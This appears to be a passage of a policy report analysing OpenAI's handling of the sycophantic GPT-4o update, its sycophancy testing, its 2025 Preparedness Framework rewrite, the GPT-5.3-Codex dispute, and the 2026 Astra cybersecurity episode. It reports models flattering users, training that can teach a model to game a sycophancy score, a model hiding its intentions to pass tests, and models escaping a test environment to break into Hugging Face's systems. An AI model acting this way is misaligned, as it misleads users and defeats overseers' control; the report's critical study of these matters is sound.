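The problem with the April update was mainly a gap in testing. OpenAI gave the update its usual review, and neither its own account nor the Times investigation describes a skipped test or a shortened schedule. Employees had described such shortcuts in GPT-4o's original launch. The update also broke no clear rule on testing. The Preparedness Framework covered only catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from it ten days earlier. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy but did not require a test for it.

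Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores, because the review had no way to measure the fault.

Still, OpenAI knew about the gap and could have closed it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, while OpenAI was still working on its own. In August 2024, OpenAI had written in its *Model Release Notes* for an earlier GPT-4o update that it was still researching how to measure changes in a model's behavior. Yet it was making such changes every few months to a product that people increasingly used for personal advice.

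OpenAI's decision to overrule the testers is harder to excuse than the missing test, because the company could have kept the old version for another week or two while staff wrote some prompts to find out whether HH flattered people. Delaying a routine update that long would have done little harm. A company can't cancel every launch that makes someone uneasy, and experts on tone may sometimes dislike what ordinary users find helpful, but OpenAI could have investigated the testers' concern without canceling the launch.

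### The version that OpenAI restored

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. GG was more balanced than HH, but it was still sycophantic. Altman had posted that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in math, science and coding.

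In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders received a run of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails got the problem "on our radar". At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

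The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The conversations alone do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. HH was available for only about four days, so it is unlikely to account for most of them. If sycophancy played a part, the versions that OpenAI left in place for months probably contributed more than the one it withdrew.

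### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised several changes to its reviews:

- It would treat problems with behavior, including personality, deception and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give hands-on checks more weight.
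- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before launch, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Three months after the withdrawal, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. It also asked who had authorized the launch. According to the Times investigation, Turley oversaw the update, but the investigation does not establish who gave final approval.

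OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, provides the best evidence of change. On a sycophancy test that OpenAI built from conversations resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145, its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, with lower scores being better. In an early trial with real users, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

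These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way can learn to score well while remaining sycophantic, much as HH had learned to please the people rating it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that this kind of training may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice. In a related area, Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

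In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its tests to include sets of prompts on emotional reliance and on signs of psychosis or mania. The next month, it reported that both subjects were part of its standard safety review before launch. GPT-5.1, released that month, did worse on both than its predecessor, according to *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests measured.

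By 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who respond to the model over a long conversation, which finds this kind of problem much better than single prompts do. But neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives a separate sycophancy score in its safety results. Emotional reliance is related but different, since a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

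OpenAI faced a similar choice to the one over HH with its August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous model in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers on this subject in its trial with real users, so it released the model and said it would keep investigating the difference. As with HH, OpenAI gave more weight to a live trial than to a warning. This time, though, it had checked the trial for harmful answers instead of relying on users' approval, and it told the public about the conflicting results.

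It is hard to tell whether OpenAI now blocks launches over a model's behavior, because a blocked launch may never become public. It did reverse another launch in June 2025, withdrawing a version of o4-mini within a week of release after automated monitoring detected more flagged content. This suggests that monitoring after release has improved, but the review before release had again missed a problem.

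OpenAI has partly kept its promise about communication. It listed known limitations when it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, and it published a full safety report with the August 2026 update to its everyday chat models, which it had not done for the April 2025 update. But several short notes on later changes to ChatGPT's style, including one from May 2026, describe only improvements. The release notes up to that date do not mention an alpha phase for volunteers.

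Sycophancy remains common across the industry. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models from seven companies on 390 scenarios designed to reveal it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. Across all the models, 94% of the failures it cited came after the first reply, so a test that stops at one answer would miss most of them.

A system prompt telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its failures to 3.1%. But the same prompt raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% in another 110 scenarios, which tested whether models could give support when it was warranted. A company that tests only for flattery could make its chatbot too harsh without noticing.

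After making its chatbot safer, OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make it more appealing. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the older model. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

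## The April 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3. The first version, from December 2023, required OpenAI to score a model's risk before release and allowed release only if the score was medium or lower. By 2025, critics were accusing OpenAI of ignoring parts of it, including the promises of outside audits and tests on fine-tuned models. The second version removed or weakened both promises but also added some new duties.

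### The two versions compared

| Subject | First version (2023) | Second version (2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Five other subjects get research only | Looser |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Little by itself |
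| Condition for release | A score of medium or below with safeguards on | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Better evidence, vaguer standard |
| Models to test | Tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards, plus major agents used only inside OpenAI | Clearer, mostly tighter |
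| Fine-tuned versions | Versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Versions that almost never refuse, with fine-tuning where attackers could do it too, as with open weights | Dropped a promise rarely kept |
| Outside audits | Independent auditors will check the results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available | Dropped a promise not kept |
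| Public reporting | No duty | Results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Tighter |
| Models that act against instructions | One sentence, about critical risk | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity | Tighter |
| Who decides | The chief executive; the board can overrule and receives documents without asking | The chief executive; the board can overrule, and its safety committee can require documents | Looser |

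Both the old and new versions of the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model with a dangerous ability once it had contained the danger. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously refused to release anything above medium. The change was smaller than this sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk score after safeguards.

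The rewrite changed how OpenAI would show that its safeguards worked. In the first version, it planned to rerun its tests with the safeguards on. A model trained to refuse would do badly on a biological weapons test by refusing, even if a user with a good jailbreak could still get the answers. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Instead, its staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a severe harm could happen, matches safeguards to each, and gives evidence that they hold, such as the results of experts trying to break them.

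That method is better, but OpenAI did not specify what result would count as passing. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman observed that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard for any level of danger, so the phrase hardly commits OpenAI to anything.

The rules on which models to test are a clearer improvement. If staff disagree about whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. When Altman and Murati discussed whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, outsiders could not tell who had final authority. OpenAI also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes to an existing model that can require a new assessment. Fine-tuning was one of the two GPT-4 features that lacked the safety board's approval in 2022.

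In the new framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for its decision, but only for "major deployments", and it sets no deadline. Under these terms, OpenAI could still have launched deep research 23 days before publishing its system card, and it could probably still have called GPT-4.1 too minor to need one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

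### What the change log leaves out

OpenAI attached a log of 12 "key changes" to the new version, which discloses several cuts. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, made nuclear and radiological threats a subject for research, and removed the low and medium levels. It also gave less priority to safety drills, the emergency exercises it had planned to hold about once a year, and said it would red-team its safeguards continuously instead. Most of the other entries describe additions or clarifications.

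OpenAI did not list the end of its audit promise in the log. In the first version, it had promised that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI ignored this commitment and calls the replacement "weaker but more honest".

METR and Apollo Research had tested several OpenAI models by then, but they ran their own tests rather than checking OpenAI's scores. The closest thing to an audit was METR's review of the methods behind the gpt-oss study, four months after OpenAI had dropped its promise of audits. Under the first version, someone "will" audit the results, but OpenAI's own leaders and advisers chose when. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had never missed an audit, though the promise meant little when nobody had to schedule one.

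The change to fine-tuned testing is also hard to find. In the relevant entry, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. A reader would have to compare the two texts to discover that OpenAI no longer promises to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, compared them and wrote on X, "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." He also said he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document, which no law required.

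Several changes to the board's role are missing too. OpenAI no longer promises to send directors monthly risk reports or documents they have not requested, and the chief executive no longer has to consult them when appointing the Safety Advisory Group. The board's safety committee will have "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but directors have to know what to ask for. The promise to send information unasked was worth keeping, because in 2022 OpenAI's directors learned of the India test from an employee who mentioned it in passing.

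The new version also does not name the Preparedness team, which had been responsible for the tests. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Disbanding the team would have violated the 2023 framework but would not violate the 2025 version.

OpenAI moved some of the danger thresholds as well, and the log explains only what High and Critical mean in general:

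- In biology, a model that helped anyone at all, even someone with no training, to make a known weapon used to count as critical. It now counts as High, so OpenAI may keep developing it and release it with safeguards.
- In AI research, the old critical level included a model that could, for example, find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency on its own. The new level requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.
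- In cybersecurity, one route to the critical level required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The new wording is "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model can reach sooner.

The first two changes loosen the rules and the third tightens them. OpenAI may have had good reasons for all three, since it had called the original thresholds speculative. But the thresholds determine when OpenAI must stop developing a model, so a list of key changes should have included all three changes.

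### Why persuasion no longer qualified

In the second version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the danger.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
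4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it after it begins.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't specify which criteria persuasion fails, but it emphasized severity. A propaganda campaign can do great damage, but it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to one. Persuasion also fits the last criterion poorly, because opinions usually change slowly and other people can argue back. In OpenAI's voice study of GPT-4o, the effect on political preferences had almost vanished after a week, although an election result is harder to reverse than an opinion.

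The case is weaker on the other criteria. The fourth criterion takes cost into account, and AI makes tailored persuasion very cheap, even though propaganda is old. OpenAI had also measured persuasion in thousands of people, though it later disowned some of its higher ratings for GPT-4o.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the decision. He thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with persuasion through its terms of service, because the risk was vaguer than that of a chemical attack and hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal "seems right". He worried somewhat about manipulation and deception, but less about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had mostly measured. Persuasion can also do good, as when researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

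Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called "downgrading deception" a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. The change was partly a relabeling. In 2023, OpenAI had kept its deception tests under persuasion. The new version covers a model's deception of its overseers under a research category called Undermining Safeguards, but has no equivalent category for deception of the general public.

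Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. Ten days after the rewrite, OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which seems to prove her right. But the old persuasion category would not have caught that update, since OpenAI's tests were mainly about politics and the threshold was influence over a whole country.

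The best objection to removing persuasion is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He points to the critical level in the first version, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Such a model could probably do severe and irreversible harm, for instance by persuading officials to hand over secrets. The five criteria may exclude the persuasive ability that models had in 2025, but they do not obviously exclude ability at the critical level. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's own model o3, when evaluating the company's argument, produced a recommendation to reinstate persuasion as at least a research category, the status OpenAI gave nuclear threats. This would have taken little effort and would have kept someone watching for models to approach the critical level.

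OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well catch more real propaganda than a laboratory test, but none produces a score that can stop a release. Persuasion was the category in which GPT-4o had received its highest risk rating, which fits Bogen's worry that companies might drop risks just as their models approach them.

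### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The most criticized addition lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that "we may adjust our requirements". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn this signaled that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

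The clause is stricter than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model. It must then conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already download a model that helps with hacking, strict limits on OpenAI's equivalent will frustrate honest users and barely slow down criminals. The clause also doesn't necessarily lead to successive cuts to safety standards, because two companies that each promise to stay safer than the other cannot take turns undercutting each other. The lowest standard would come from a company that had made no such promise.

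That standard could be very low, however. The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent users from removing its safeguards, so almost any protection OpenAI kept would be "more protective". The condition about overall risk would then be almost the only limit on relaxing safeguards, and only OpenAI assesses it. Small increases in risk can also add up, even if no single one looks important. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1% and each relaxed release adds 0.05 percentage points. Ten such releases would raise the chance to 1.5%.

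Outsiders could check some of the conditions:

| Condition | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| The rival released a High or Critical model | Largely, by testing the model, though OpenAI's exact thresholds for High are not all public |
| The change does not meaningfully raise overall risk | Hardly, because it depends on OpenAI's estimate of what attackers would otherwise do |
| OpenAI announces the change | Only if it does so, since silence could also mean that nothing changed |
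| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective | Partly. Testers can compare refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, but they cannot see how well either company monitors users or protects its model from theft |

"More protective" is also ambiguous when one company's models are better at refusing harmful requests and the other company has better monitoring. OpenAI does not explain how it would weigh refusals against monitoring.

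Another part of the framework already allows the Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how rivals protect their models, when it decides whether safeguards are good enough for any High model. OpenAI does not have to announce this publicly. It could therefore let a rival's weak safeguards influence an ordinary decision without invoking the clause.

Stein-Perlman, a critic of OpenAI, thought the clause was good. He did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals, but he preferred a promise to announce such a change and share evidence to no promise at all. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

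### How much the framework binds OpenAI

Stein-Perlman thought the second version was better organized than the first and covered the dangers more clearly. He particularly welcomed its attention to models used inside the company that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

He was much less happy with the proposed evidence that a model is aligned. OpenAI suggests red teaming the model, or checking that earlier models behaved well in use. A model that was hiding its intentions could pass such tests by misbehaving only rarely after release. He also thought the security section had many sound principles, such as limiting access, but little that an outsider could verify. Overall, he thought OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted, and that neither the advisory group nor the board would successfully object.

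Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion in an academic paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified each clause by strength, according to whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. Only a demand is impossible to work around, and they found many requests for safety measures but no demands. They also compared the framework with a catalog of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that OpenAI prioritized evaluating only some of the risks in three of them.

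The paper's title is accurate, but its method makes the result nearly inevitable. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". Any company's voluntary policy would fail the same test, because no document can force a chief executive to follow it. The count of 24 is also a little unfair because, as the paper acknowledges, OpenAI meant the framework only for the most severe harms and tests for many others elsewhere.

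Coggins and colleagues' more useful finding is that the chief executive may still decide without the Safety Advisory Group, as in 2023, so only the board can overrule a bad decision. They thought even this check was compromised because Altman co-led the board's safety committee. However, they relied on an announcement from May 2024, and Altman had left the committee that September.

Some evidence now suggests that the committee does act. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in Musk v. Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and adds that Kolter described no pushback. Kolter did not name the models in the quoted passage, so it is unclear whether they include any of the disputed releases. Still, Stein-Perlman's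 prediction that no objection would succeed looks too pessimistic.

### The first High ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It had no firm proof that the agent could help a novice make a weapon, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and it did the same for gpt-5-thinking the next month. Acting before it was certain was the stricter choice, which counts in favor of the new rules. A High rating in biology soon became routine for OpenAI's leading models.

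OpenAI took longer to rate a model High for cybersecurity. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, to be very capable at hacking but below the High threshold. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman called "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence and was being cautious.

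### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the framework with this release and had therefore broken SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

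The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires for models rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are needed because a model that is skilled at hacking and does not follow instructions might disable OpenAI's own monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI had included this interpretation in the system card it released with the model.

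The framework's wording offers some support for both sides, but a literal reading favors the Midas Project. In the column that lists required safeguards, OpenAI wrote that High cybersecurity models need protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy are in the neighboring column, which explains the risk.

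An appendix supports OpenAI's reading by allowing a company to meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model lacks the autonomy to do harm. So even if the rule applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have satisfied it with good evidence that the model lacked that autonomy. This would have been a stronger defense than arguing that the rule did not apply, but it would have required convincing tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes a model that can "take on long-running tasks" involving research and tools. The ability to do long coding jobs doesn't show that a model could carry out cyberattacks unsupervised, but it makes a lack of autonomy harder to assume.

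The literal text also ties the safeguards to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so selling the model to the public would not by itself trigger them. To prove a breach, the Midas Project would need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex and what controls were in place, information outsiders usually can't see.

The ambiguity predates this release. Stein-Perlman wrote in April 2025 that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". That makes bad faith less likely, but OpenAI still had ten months to fix the wording after Stein-Perlman flagged it, and clarified the rule only in the report on the first model that the rule affected.

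The Midas Project has the better argument on the wording alone, but the available evidence does not establish a violation, and no official finding has settled the question. In July 2026, The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* still listed the case under "evading the rules". In September, Not For Private Gain said only that "some have claimed" a violation.

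A similar complaint might be harder to bring now. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach. But Not For Private Gain points out that the new document mostly covers models released outside the company and omits some of the Preparedness Framework's firmer promises, such as halting development at the Critical level. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for violating the new document, so promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework may again be voluntary.

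### A Critical model before the rules for one

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. It wrote that it would halt development of any such model until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year.

The first such model arrived before the update. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company was already dealing with an incident it had disclosed in July, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

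OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved Astra's work to more isolated computers and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. The company's willingness to delay training and use this much computing power suggests that it took its framework seriously.

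But OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. It formally rated Astra Critical on September 1, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, still without having revised the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these included monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity and training the model to refuse more reliably.

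OpenAI can argue that it met the condition for resuming development, because it had specified safeguards in its public posts and the framework did not require them to appear anywhere in particular. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising measures it should have settled beforehand. That criticism seems right, because OpenAI wrote the rules early so that it would not have to judge what was safe enough while a finished model was waiting for release.

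The decision to drop regular safety drills also looks worse after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to the same report. Drills might not have changed that judgment, but OpenAI had originally planned them to practice this sort of decision.

On August 18 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and on September 28 it was still working out how to codify its new practices. The entries from October 7 to November 9 in *Safety*, OpenAI's list of its announcements, include a revised Model Spec but no revised Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes OpenAI's safeguards from training to release.
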